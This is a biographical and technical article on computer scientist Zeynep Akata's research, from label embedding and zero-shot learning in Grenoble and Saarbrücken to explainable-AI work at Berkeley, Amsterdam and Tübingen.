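# Zeynep Akata: career and research from Grenoble to Munich

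## What did Zeynep Akata study, and what did the doctorate in Grenoble produce?

Zeynep Akata is a computer scientist who works on explainable machine learning, which tries to make the decisions of learned models understandable to people. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Zeynep Akata*, she is a Liesel Beckmann Distinguished Professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and directs the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre. Her doctorate was on automatically labelling very large collections of pictures, but one idea in it later mattered for explanation.

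### Education and the doctoral contract

Akata studied computer engineering at Trakya University in Turkey from 2004 to 2008 and finished first in the faculty. She then did a master's degree in media informatics at RWTH Aachen in Germany (2008–2010) on a scholarship from TÜBİTAK, the Turkish state research council. These details come from her curriculum vitae of about 2017. She worked on her master's thesis with Christian Bauckhage at Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute in Sankt Augustin. The thesis was on non-negative matrix factorization for image classification. This technique approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two much smaller ones, and none of the three tables may contain negative entries. Because the components can't cancel each other out, they often correspond to recognisable parts of the pictures.

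Akata began her doctorate in January 2011, a month after she finished at Aachen, according to her old web page in Grenoble. She had a CIFRE contract, a French arrangement in which a company and a public laboratory share a doctoral student and the state pays part of the cost. The laboratory was LEAR, a computer vision team at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and the company was Xerox, through its European research centre in nearby Meylan. LEAR's *Activity Report 2012* (2012) lists eleven doctoral students, two of them on Xerox contracts, and describes the joint project as finding images from text queries and text from images.

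Akata defended the thesis, *Contributions to large-scale learning for image classification*, on 6 January 2014. Cordelia Schmid, who led LEAR, directed it, and Florent Perronnin of Xerox co-directed it. Zaid Harchaoui of INRIA co-wrote the papers that came out of it. The title page gives the degree as doctor of the Université de Grenoble, though people often use the later name, Université Grenoble Alpes. One of the two external reviewers was Christoph Lampert, first author of the paper on the method that Akata aims to outperform in the second half of the thesis.

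### Training a classifier on millions of pictures

Image classification means choosing the label or labels that describe what is in a picture. Software of the time did this in two stages. The first used a hand-designed method to turn the picture into a descriptor, a long list of numbers. Akata mostly used Fisher vectors, which record how small patches of a picture deviate from a statistical model of typical patches. The second stage, the classifier, learned from examples. A linear classifier has one weight per descriptor entry for every class. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results for each class, and picks the label with the largest total.

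The difficulty was the size of the data. ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures from the web, had about 21,000 classes and 14 million images by then. A descriptor with 100,000 entries takes up about 0.8 megabytes, so descriptors for the 1.2 million training pictures of the 2010 ImageNet competition take up nearly a terabyte, far more than an ordinary computer's working memory.

Akata's first contribution was a comparison of training objectives, the formulas that define what counts as a mistake while the classifier learns. The literature disagreed about them. Rifkin and Klautau had argued in 2004 that the simplest objective was as accurate as any other, while Weston and colleagues reported in 2010 that their ranking method, WSABIE, beat everything. The candidates were these:

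- One-vs-rest trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class.
- The multiclass objective penalises only the wrong label with the highest score.
- Ranking penalises every wrong label that outscores the right one, and all of them equally.
- Weighted ranking charges more for mistakes near the top. Slipping from first place to second costs 1, from tenth to eleventh only 1/10.

In one-vs-rest training with a thousand classes, about 999 of every 1,000 pictures are negative examples for any one classifier, which can then do well by labelling nearly every picture negative. Rebalancing corrects this problem by setting a fixed number of negatives for each positive.

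Akata's defence slides, *Contributions to Large-Scale Learning for Image Classification* (2014), give results on two datasets. The 2010 competition data has 1.4 million pictures, including test pictures, in 1,000 classes, and a larger part of ImageNet has 9 million pictures in 10,184 classes. The figures are the percentage of test pictures whose top-scoring label was correct.

| Classes and descriptor size | One-vs-rest | One-vs-rest, rebalanced | Multiclass | Ranking | Weighted ranking |
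|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes, 4,000 entries | 15.8 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 20.8 | 24.1 |
| 1,000 classes, 130,000 entries | 45.9 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 10,184 classes, 4,000 entries | 3.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 10,184 classes, 130,000 entries | – | 19.1 | – | – | 17.9 |

Rebalanced one-vs-rest leads in three of the four rows. Akata writes in the thesis abstract that it beats all other methods, but in the second row it comes last, with all five methods within half a point of one another. If a picture counts as correct whenever the right label is among the top five, weighted ranking comes first in that setting, with 66.5 against 65.9. Akata's explanation is that the choice of objective hardly matters when the descriptor is large enough. In that case one-vs-rest is still more convenient, because each classifier trains independently and the work splits easily across machines.

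The rest of her advice concerned training. Stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the weights after each picture, suits data that do not fit in memory. A small constant step size is good enough, and stopping early can replace an explicit penalty on large weights, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. Accuracy varied greatly between classes. On the 10,184 classes, the classifier recognised 92 percent of the star anise pictures, 5 percent of the hares and none of the felt fungus.

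Xerox and INRIA used the approach in the 2012 ImageNet competition, which a deep neural network won by a wide margin. Descriptors learned by such networks soon replaced hand-designed ones, so the accuracies in the table are now of historical interest.

### Attribute label embedding

The second contribution has held up better, since it does not depend on where the descriptor comes from. It started from a shortage of labelled pictures. ImageNet had plenty of pictures of common things but very few of the jerboa kangaroo, and only experts can label species that look alike. In the extreme case, a class has no labelled training pictures at all, and the task of recognising it anyway is called zero-shot learning.

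This requires outside knowledge about the class, which in Akata's work mostly meant attributes, or properties people can name, such as "striped" or "red beak". Many classes share them, so a model can learn what stripes look like from tigers and use that to recognize zebras. Lampert and colleagues had published the standard method, Direct Attribute Prediction, in 2009. It trains one classifier per attribute, then multiplies the probabilities to find the class whose attribute list best fits the picture.

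Akata, Perronnin and colleagues raise several objections to this in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, the full journal account of 2016. The attribute classifiers are trained without regard to the final task, so they may predict attributes well but classes poorly. Multiplying the probabilities treats attributes as independent, but they overlap heavily. In one test, compressing 85 animal attributes into 25 numbers lowered accuracy by less than two points. The method also has no natural way to use a few labelled pictures that become available later, or other kinds of knowledge, such as a family tree of species.

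Their alternative puts the class labels themselves into a space of attributes, which is what "label embedding" means. It works as follows.

1. Turn the picture x into its descriptor θ(x), a vector with D entries (65,536 in the main experiments).
2. Turn each class y into a vector φ(y) with E entries, one per attribute.
3. Compute a compatibility score for every class, F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where W is a D × E matrix of learned weights.
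4. Answer with the class that has the highest score.

The product θ(x)ᵀW gives the picture one score per attribute. Suppose the attributes are stripes, hooves and wings, and a picture gets the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Zebra has the vector (1, 1, 0) and horse has (0, 1, 0). Zebra scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and horse scores 0.8, so the program answers "zebra". It can do this without any zebras in the training pictures because it learned W from other animals and a person supplied the fact that zebras have stripes and hooves.

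A class with many attributes has more terms to add up, so its score can be too high. Suppose a picture of a plain horse has attribute scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0. Zebra gets 0.9 and horse gets 0.8, so the picture is wrongly labeled a zebra. Scaling every class vector to length one corrects this, because zebra's score drops to 0.9/√2, about 0.64, while horse's stays at 0.8. In the experiments, this scaling raised accuracy from 44.9 to 48.5 percent on animals and from 22.7 to 26.9 percent on birds.

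That leaves the learning of W. The training starts from random weights and draws a labelled picture x with its correct class y. It then draws wrong classes at random until it finds one, ȳ, whose score is not at least 1 below the score of the correct class. When it does, it changes the weights:

W ← W + η β θ(x)[φ(y) − φ(ȳ)]ᵀ

Here η is the step size. With plain yes-or-no vectors, any attribute that the two classes share cancels out in the bracket, so confusing a tiger with a lion changes the weights for stripes but not those for paws. The factor β scales the correction according to the estimated rank of the correct class. If the first draw violates the margin, the correct class is probably far down the list, so the correction should be large. With 40 training classes, a violation on the first draw gives β = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/39, about 4.25, while a violation first found on the twentieth draw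 gives β = 1.

### Results on animals and birds

Akata, Perronnin and colleagues presented the method in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification* at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in June 2013. They tested it on two public image collections. Animals with Attributes has about 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. The model learned from 40 classes and then had to tell apart the other 10, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Caltech-UCSD Birds has about 11,800 pictures of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes from a field guide. The model learned from 150 species and was tested on the other 50, where guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

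Xerox applied for a US patent on 21 June 2013, and the published application, *Label-Embedding View of Attribute-Based Recognition* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2014), includes accuracies from that period. On animals, the new method reached 37.4 percent, slightly above the 36.1 percent for Direct Attribute Prediction. On birds, it reached 18.0 percent against 10.5. Both methods did better in the journal article, partly because the team stopped compressing the descriptors. There, the new method reached 48.5 percent against 41.0 on animals and 26.9 against 12.3 on birds.

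About half of label embedding's 7.5-point lead on animals comes from its use of graded attribute values. Ten students had rated the animals' attributes, and averaging their votes gives graded values, which label embedding can use directly and the older method cannot easily handle. With yes-or-no attributes, label embedding got 44.6 percent on animals. On birds, it led by 10 points even with yes-or-no attributes.

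The ranking objective itself contributed little. When Akata and colleagues trained W with the multiclass objective instead, they got 47.9 percent on animals, almost the same as with ranking, and the two objectives tied on birds. Regression, which fits the attribute vectors without comparing classes, got 44.5 percent on animals. On birds it got 21.6 percent, about five points below the other two. The improvement seems to come from training W directly for classification.

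Information other than attributes can also go into φ(y). The team tried the position of each class in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, which gave 40.4 percent on animals. They also tried word vectors that a program had learned from Wikipedia, which gave 32.5 percent. The Wikipedia vectors did worst on both collections, but they required no human annotation.

When labelled pictures of the new classes are available, the method can adjust the class vectors as well as W, with a penalty for moving the vectors far from the original attributes. In the patent application's experiments, it did as well with two pictures per bird species as WSABIE, which learns its class vectors from pictures alone, did with twenty. The advantage disappears when data are plentiful. When trained on about half of all the bird pictures, with every species included, plain one-vs-rest got 26.6 percent and label embedding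 with attributes got 21.6 percent.

After six years, the patent office granted Xerox's patent *Label-embedding view of attribute-based recognition* on 25 June 2019. The inventors are Akata, Perronnin, Harchaoui and Schmid, and its claims cover cataloguing and retrieving images.

A side result in the journal article is relevant to Akata's later work, which used attributes to explain a classifier's decisions. The team had not trained W to predict attributes, so the scores in θ(x)ᵀW might have been meaningless to a person. They measured how reliably these scores separate pictures with an attribute from pictures without it, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The average was 72.7 on animals, the same as for the older method, whose classifiers learn attributes directly. On birds it was 59.4, against 64.8 for the older method. Results again varied widely between attributes. The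 model was above 90 for "lives in ocean" but below 50 for "hibernates", a property that a photograph seldom shows.

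## How did the postdoctoral years in Saarbrücken and Berkeley lead to explainable AI?

In March 2014, two months after defending her thesis, Akata became a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany. She spent three years there in the group of Bernt Schiele, who works on computer vision. In her first month there, she received the Lise Meitner Award for Excellent Women in Computer Science, too early for it to recognise work she did in Saarbrücken. Her curriculum vitae lists the award as a prize of the institute, while her group's page, Helmholtz Munich's *Zeynep Akata*, attributes it to the Max Planck Society, the institute's parent body. In 2015 she sat on the award's organising committee.

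### From attributes to sentences

Akata's label embedding relied mainly on attributes, which are expensive because experts have to supply them and may have to revise the list whenever a new class is added. Since anyone can describe a bird in a sentence, Schiele's group and researchers at the University of Michigan collected five descriptions for each picture in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection. A network that learned to match these sentences to pictures recognised unfamiliar species better than the best attribute methods of the time.

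Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, used the same sentences to generate pictures. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A generative adversarial network has two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers and an encoded sentence into a 64-by-64-pixel picture, and the discriminator scores pictures as real or fake. In the simplest version, the discriminator trains on real pictures with their own sentences and on generated pictures, so it is not directly trained to spot a mismatch between sentence and picture. Reed and colleagues added real pictures with the wrong sentences, which the discriminator had to score as fake. They also trained the generator on averages of two encoded sentences, which gave it more training inputs without anyone having to write new sentences.

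The generator could draw birds and flowers of species absent from its training data. Flowers looked plausible with or without the two additions, but birds looked plausible only with the averaging. Everyday scenes were incoherent on close inspection, and baseball players looked like blobs. The evidence was mostly sample pictures that readers could judge for themselves. Diffusion models have since largely replaced adversarial networks for this task.

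### The approach to Trevor Darrell

Akata told Authaler (2021), in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, that she had been using attributes to improve classifiers when she realised that they could also explain a classifier's decisions. Around 2015 she wanted a program to write explanations in ordinary language, and she wanted to work with Trevor Darrell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, whom she had never met. By her account, she saw him reading his phone during a break at a large conference and told him, "I have a data set and an idea, I need your help."

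The data set was probably the bird descriptions, since the first joint paper uses them. That paper was public by March 2016, and the team presented it in October at ECCV, a European computer vision conference. In a 2016 interview for ECCV Daily's *Women in Computer Vision*, Akata called the work the "opposite problem" to making pictures from text. She was in Darrell's group from October 2016 to March 2017, so the collaboration had produced its best-known result before she moved to Berkeley.

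### Generating Visual Explanations

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation describes what happens inside the model. In their example, the network classifies a bird as a western grebe because its filter 2 has a high activation. A justification explanation gives evidence for the decision that a user can understand, such as the grebe's red eyes. The team chose justification because it is more useful to people who know nothing about neural networks.

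A good justification has to be true of the picture and specific to the class. For a photograph of a cardinal, "a bird with a short beak" may be true, but it fits countless species. A field guide's definition is specific to cardinals but doesn't change with the photograph, so it may include a beak that is hidden in this one. A good justification would be the bird's red body, red beak and black face, provided the photograph shows all three.

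The program writes such a sentence as follows.

1. A bird classifier, which is right for 84 percent of pictures, turns the picture into 8,192 numbers and predicts a species.
2. The program looks up a vector for that species. The team had computed it by averaging the internal state of a language model over the training sentences for the species.
3. A recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of the sentence so far, combines the previous word with the picture's numbers and the species vector. It gives a probability for every possible next word.
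4. The program draws a word from these probabilities and repeats step 3 until it draws an end marker. It puts "This is a cardinal because" in front of the result.

Training reduces a loss with two parts:

Loss = −log p(w | I, C) − λ E[p(C | w̃)]

Here I is the picture, C is its species, w is a sentence that a person wrote about the picture, and w̃ is a sentence that the program generates. The first part, the relevance loss, teaches the program to predict the human sentence word by word. If it gives the next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, the word adds 2.3. (The published formula lacks the first minus sign, evidently by mistake.)

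The relevance loss rewards fluent and accurate description, but generic sentences can also score well. The second part, the discriminative loss, corrects for this. A separate network predicts the species from the generated sentence, without the picture. The reward is the probability it assigns to the correct species, p(C | w̃), weighted by λ. The reward has to apply to whole sentences because "black" and "red eye" each fit many birds, while the combination points to a bronzed cowbird. The separate network was weak. It identified the species from 22 percent of human sentences it had not been trained on, though guessing would get 0.5 percent.

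The program draws words at random, so ordinary training can't trace the reward back through the sentence to the weights. The team used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that makes each sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a sentence about a red beak and a black face earns 0.6 for "cardinal" and a sentence about a small bird earns 0.01. Training then pushes 60 times as strongly towards the first sentence.

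The team compared the full model with four reduced versions to find out which components mattered. CIDEr measures how much a generated sentence overlaps with human sentences about the same picture, giving rare phrases more weight. For the species rank, the team compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded where the correct species ranked. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five sentences for each of 91 pictures from 1 (best explanation) to 5 (worst).

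| Model | Input | Discriminative loss | CIDEr (higher is better) | Species rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | species | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | picture | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation without the discriminative loss | both | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without the species | picture | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
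| Full explanation | both | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model scores best in every column, by a clear margin on the automatic measures. The bird watchers' rankings are much weaker evidence. Random ordering would give a mean rank of 3, and the full model beat the definition model, which doesn't use the image, by only 0.14. The three models that were given the species ranked ahead of the two that were not, so the species label seems to have helped more than the image.

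Hendricks and colleagues found further evidence of this by giving the generator wrong species names. When they labelled pictures of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole "painted bunting", a very colourful species, it described colours that were not in the pictures. The picture still had some influence, because the colours described for the oriole were close to the real ones. But when the classifier makes a mistake, a generator like this is liable to produce text that supports the mistake.

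### Berkeley and the DARPA programme

In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a four-year programme to develop AI systems whose users could understand their decisions and judge when to trust them. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cites the Hendricks paper as one promising direction, in which a second network might generate explanations without anyone first working out what the original network's features mean.

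*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists Darrell's team among eleven in the programme that were building explainable systems. The team brought together Berkeley, Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the company Kitware, with Akata listed under Amsterdam, where she worked from March 2017. Its plan covered "reflexive" explanations, which come directly from the model, and "rational" ones, which take account of what the user believes.

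Akata's group page lists an "XAI grant from DARPA in 2017". DARPA's call excluded grants and offered contracts and cooperative agreements instead, and this award went to a team that Darrell led. Gunning's slide on the team does not include the sum. In her curriculum vitae, Akata also places the Berkeley stay within a collaboration funded under this call, but the dates don't fit well. Proposals were due on 1 November 2016, the nominal start was 1 May 2017, and the kick-off meeting took place later that May, after she had left. The programme more likely paid for the joint work that followed. The 2016 paper also acknowledges DARPA's support, but it was public before the call, so that support presumably came from another programme.

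### Does the explanation match the decision?

An explanation can be true of the picture and specific to the species without giving the reason for the decision. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cardinals by the feeders they visit. The generator has learned from human descriptions of beaks and faces, so it could still write about the red beak, and a user would trust the classifier for the wrong reason. This is the faithfulness objection to justification explanations. The stated aim of Hendricks and colleagues was to show that a decision is consistent with visible evidence, and they did not claim to have answered this objection. They hoped that later models would explain the internal mechanism.

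The Berkeley group soon had an example of the gap in *Attentive Explanations*, where Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) built a system that answers a question about a picture and then justifies the answer. It produces two attention maps, one for answering and one for explaining, which show how heavily it weights each region of the picture. Asked what a person was doing, the system correctly answered "skiing". The answer map centred on the skis and legs, while the explanation map highlighted other evidence mentioned in the justification. Park and colleagues concluded that a model need not use the same evidence to decide on an answer and to justify it.

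Park and colleagues also saw an advantage in having both maps, since a user who compares them can notice a mismatch. This makes the system partly introspective. But a map shows only which region the model attended to, not what it inferred from that region. They add that people's explanations do not always match their original reasoning either. That is true, but it does little to help someone check a machine's reasoning.

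*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a later version, describes the justifications as post hoc, meaning that the system produces them after the decision. Its main advance was in the data. The bird sentences were only descriptions, so the team asked people to explain answers and activities directly, for instance by completing "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". They gathered about 42,000 explanations for answers to questions and 54,000 for activities. A system trained on such data learns what people find convincing, not how it reached its own decision.

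*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) addressed a narrower problem. The 2016 generator sometimes mentioned features that are typical of a species but missing from the picture. Because most cardinals have black faces, it could learn to write "black face" whether or not the picture showed one. The new system adds a four-step check called the phrase-critic.

1. The 2016 generator writes 100 candidate sentences.
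2. A set of grammar rules cuts each sentence into phrases, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A separate model, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, finds the region that best fits each phrase and scores the match.
4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one number for the sentence. The system discards clumsy sentences and keeps the one with the highest number.

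Averaging the scores from step 3 works badly, because a correct "yellow belly" can score lower than a correct "yellow eye" when the belly has a vaguer outline. The team therefore trained the critic on pairs of sentences, one correct and one with altered details, such as "black head" in place of "red head". The critic had to score the correct sentence higher by at least 1.

The same system can also explain why a bird does not belong to another species. It takes a similar picture of the other species, lists that species' typical features and picks the one that fits the original picture worst. For example, it can explain that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it lacks black wings.

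For the main test, online workers judged sentences for 2,000 pictures. In the results table, 61.97 percent of the critic's sentences were entirely correct, against 52.10 percent for the 2016 generator, but the paper's running text gives 59.67 and 51.49. The gain is eight to ten points, and roughly four in ten of the critic's sentences still contained an error. In one case, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the system described the beak as red.

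The phrase-critic makes the sentence more likely to be true of the picture, but it does not compare the sentence with the classifier's reasoning. The classifier that relies on feeders would pass as long as the cardinal's beak and face were visible. Hendricks and colleagues say they aim for rationalisations, not introspective explanations. Akata later compared this kind of explanation to questioning a witness in court to see whether the story is consistent, which is apt because a consistent witness can still be wrong about what happened.

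### Checking the zero-shot results

Zero-shot learning remained the other half of Akata's work in Saarbrücken. By 2017 new methods were appearing every year, each apparently better than the last. In *Zero-Shot Learning: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) tested ten of them under the same conditions. The subtitle refers to the number of new methods, the lack of an agreed way to compare them, and flawed evaluations. Yongqin Xian was a doctoral student whom Akata supervised with Schiele.

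The worst flaw was that some of the supposedly unseen animals had been in the neural networks' training data. Researchers had begun to take descriptors from networks trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, which included 6 of the 10 animals in the standard zero-shot test, among them the giant panda and the hippopotamus. The team proposed new splits with the same number of test classes, none of them from the 1,000.

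Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) extended the study in *Zero-Shot Learning*, and the journal version appeared in 2019. They also found that two methods had reported results for a collection of scenes using 10 test classes instead of the standard 72. Another method had used descriptors from a network trained on scenes that overlapped with the test.

The new splits lowered scores considerably on the animals, where Akata's label embedding fell from 78.6 to 59.9 percent and a competing method, SAE, fell from 80.6 to 53.0. On birds, where only one test species overlapped, label embedding changed little, from 53.2 to 54.9.

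Xian and colleagues also argued for a harder test, generalised zero-shot learning, in which the program may answer with any class, old or new. Label embedding got only 16.8 percent of the new animals right, against 76.1 percent of the familiar ones, because it kept giving new animals familiar names. Direct Attribute Prediction, the older method, got 0 percent of the new animals right and 88.7 percent of the familiar ones. The team combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. This gives label embedding 27.5 and Direct Attribute Prediction 0, whereas a plain average would put them almost level, at 46.5 and 44.4.

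Akata had co-developed three of the methods that the study compared, and Christoph Lampert, who joined for the extended version, had co-developed another, Direct Attribute Prediction. Label embedding, one of Akata's methods, had the best harmonic mean on three of the five attribute collections. To address the suspicion of bias, the team reran other groups' public code and mostly came close to the published figures. They also released a new animal collection with 37,322 freely licensed pictures, because the original one's pictures were not public, so nobody could try newer networks on them.

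## What did Akata build in Amsterdam and Tübingen?

Akata left Berkeley in March 2017 to become a tenure-track assistant professor in Max Welling's machine learning group at the University of Amsterdam, where she stayed until 2019. She also kept a senior post at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken until 2023.

### The Delta Lab

In Amsterdam, Akata worked in the UvA-Bosch Delta (Deep Learning Technologies Amsterdam) Lab, which the university and the German engineering company Bosch opened in April 2017. According to Bosch's *Artificial intelligence*, the company paid €3 million over four years to support ten doctoral students and postdocs. They worked with Bosch's AI researchers on the basics of deep learning, with cars as the obvious application. Bosch gave the example of an automated car that can tell a playing child from a ball rolling across the street.

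Helmholtz Munich lists Akata as the lab's scientific director. Her curriculum vitae from about 2017 and the lab's page *Delta Lab 1 Members* both name Welling and Arnold Smeulders, a computer vision professor, as the directors, so she presumably held her title under them. Sources also differ on her academic rank. The Alfried Krupp Foundation's *Computer scientist Zeynep Akata Schulz receives the €1 million Alfried Krupp Prize* (2023) gives it as associate professor, but the foundation's later page, *2023 Alfried Krupp Prize*, gives it as assistant professor, as do all the other sources.

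She co-supervised two doctoral students in the lab, Victor Garcia Satorras with Welling and Sadaf Gulshad with Smeulders. The partnership between the university and Bosch continued after she left, and they announced a successor, Delta Lab 2, in 2022.

### Generating features for unseen classes

Akata's post in Saarbrücken, listed as "senior researcher" in her curriculum vitae and "senior group leader" on later pages, was for zero-shot learning from images and language. In her own tests of generalised zero-shot learning, label embedding trained only on pictures of familiar classes kept misclassifying pictures of new classes as familiar ones, a problem that remained after she left.

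*Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017), presented at CVPR in 2018, describes a generator that synthesizes the missing training data. The generator produces the 2,048 numbers that a standard image network would compute from a picture, rather than the picture itself. This is easier, and a classifier needs only those numbers.

1. An image network turns the real pictures of the familiar classes into feature vectors x.
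2. The generator receives random numbers and a class description c, such as a list of attributes, and produces an artificial vector x̃.
3. A discriminator scores vectors together with their class descriptions, and the two networks train against each other, as in the earlier work on making pictures from sentences.
4. After training, the generator receives the descriptions of the unseen classes and produces as many vectors for each as the team wants.
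5. An ordinary classifier trains on the real vectors of the familiar classes and the artificial vectors of the new ones.

A vector can look realistic and still be useless for telling two species apart. The team therefore added a second term to the generator's loss:

Generator's loss = −E[D(x̃, c)] − β E[log P(y | x̃)]

D is the discriminator's score. P(y | x̃) is the probability that a classifier trained on real vectors assigns to the intended class y, and β, set to 0.01, weights this term. The term serves the same purpose as the discriminative loss for bird explanations, which rewarded sentences that identified the right species.

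The table compares label embedding, the strongest earlier method on all four collections, with an ordinary classifier trained with generated features. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Collection | Method | New classes | Familiar classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Label embedding | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| Birds | Generated features | 43.7 | 57.7 | 49.7 |
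| Flowers | Label embedding | 13.3 | 61.6 | 21.9 |
| Flowers | Generated features | 59.0 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Scenes | Label embedding | 21.8 | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| Scenes | Generated features | 42.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Animals | Label embedding | 16.8 | 76.1 | 27.5 |
| Animals | Generated features | 57.9 | 61.4 | 59.6 |

Most of these large gains come from the features, not the change of classifier. Label embedding trained with the same generated features reached 47.9 on birds and 52.0 on animals. Accuracy on familiar classes held steady for flowers and scenes but fell by almost 15 points for animals, although Xian and colleagues write that the method maintains it.

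They also tried generating whole pictures from sentences and extracting features from the pictures. This helped on flowers, though less than generating features directly. On birds it lowered the harmonic mean from 45.1 to 31.9, while generated features raised it to 54.0. Many of the artificial birds looked convincing but lacked the details that distinguish species. On ImageNet, where the only class descriptions were word vectors, accuracy on the unseen classes closest to the training classes nearly doubled, but only to 10 percent.

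### The chair in Tübingen

In October 2019, at 33, Akata moved to the University of Tübingen in southern Germany as a W3 professor, the highest professorial grade in Germany. The university had created the chair within its Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a large research programme with federal and state funding. From 2020 she was also a senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has a site in Tübingen.

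By late 2021, Akata's core team had about a dozen doctoral students and postdocs, according to Authaler. Some worked on medical imaging or self-driving cars, others on models that learn from sound and video together. She supervised several students through ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers that had made her a fellow in 2018. Each ELLIS doctoral student has a second supervisor at another university or a company. According to Helmholtz Munich, Akata supervised Jae Myung Kim with Cordelia Schmid, her own doctoral supervisor; Karsten Roth with Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind; and Anders Christensen with Ole Winther in Denmark.

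### DEXIM and its money

Much of the group's work came under DEXIM (Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines), for which Akata won a European Research Council (ERC) Starting Grant in 2019. She told Authaler that people had advised her against applying yet, which made her more motivated to apply.

*Periodic Reporting for period 3*, in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists the project's three questions: how to build systems that explain their decisions in natural language across a variety of vision tasks, how to do this with less human supervision, and how agents working on a common task can communicate in a way that people can interpret.

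The grant's total is harder to establish. The CORDIS entry for *Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines* lists €1,108,750 for Helmholtz Munich in Neuherberg, where the grant later moved with her, but this is the share of one of two beneficiaries. Starting Grants are normally capped at €1.5 million over five years, so the other share was probably under €400,000. The third reporting period covered only July to December 2023, her last six months in Tübingen.

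### A common test for explanations

The group worked with researchers at Oxford on the first question. By 2021 several systems could answer a question about a picture and justify the answer in a sentence, but each team had evaluated its system by different rules. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) gave four of these systems the same test on three datasets.

One dataset was new, with over 430,000 examples. Each has a picture, a statement about it, a label for whether the picture supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open, and a human explanation. The team made it by merging two existing collections, which introduced labelling errors. In a sample, 39 percent of the "leaves it open" labels were wrong, because the original annotators had seen only a caption and the picture showed more. Automatic filtering reduced this to 24 percent, so the training data remain noisy. Human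 workers relabelled the "leaves it open" examples in the validation and test sets.

Online workers first answered each question, then judged whether the system's explanation justified the answer. The team discarded a worker's rating if their own answer was wrong. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Three people rated each explanation, and each system had 300 explanations per dataset, all for questions it had answered correctly. The overall score is the explanation score multiplied by the system's accuracy. The team's new system answered 79.5 percent of the new dataset correctly and scored 68.9 for its explanations, giving an overall score of 54.8.

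The new system's explanations scored an average of 68.5 over the three datasets, compared with 62.8 for the next best system and 79.3 for human explanations. The system that Akata had built with Park and the Berkeley group came last, with 59.2. When it was given a street scene and the statement that people were flying kites at the beach, it generated the explanation "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time."

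The only information the runner-up got from the picture was a list of the objects in it. Much of its score came from using GPT-2, an early language model that was good at writing plausible sentences. Judges who ask whether a sentence justifies an answer can't tell whether the system used that reason. The benchmark also gives no credit for explaining a wrong answer, even when the explanation accurately shows why the system went wrong. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation gives the system's actual reasons, to future work.

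They also compared the automatic measures with human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations. The highest correlation was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. CIDEr, which had provided much of the evidence for the 2016 bird explanations, reached 0.25, and its correlation on the hardest dataset was not statistically significant. The tasks differ, but these low correlations are a reason to trust the bird watchers' modest verdict over the larger gains on automatic measures.

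### DNA in place of attributes

The second question, learning with less supervision, continued the zero-shot work. Describing classes by attributes takes experts, and word vectors are learned from text, which hardly exists for most insects. But biologists already identify species by DNA barcodes, short sections of a particular gene that differ between species. *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with DNA as Side Information* (Badirli, Akata and colleagues, 2021) used these barcodes to describe each class. Akata's co-authors were at Purdue University and its joint campus with Indiana University in Indianapolis.

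The program uses a hierarchy of species and models each familiar one as a cluster of image features. For a species without training pictures, it finds the familiar species with the most similar DNA and uses their clusters to estimate the new one's. It then assigns a photograph of an unfamiliar beetle to the species whose expected cluster fits best. The photographer doesn't need DNA from that beetle, but a DNA barcode for its species must be on record. The method assumes that genetic relatives look alike, which isn't always true.

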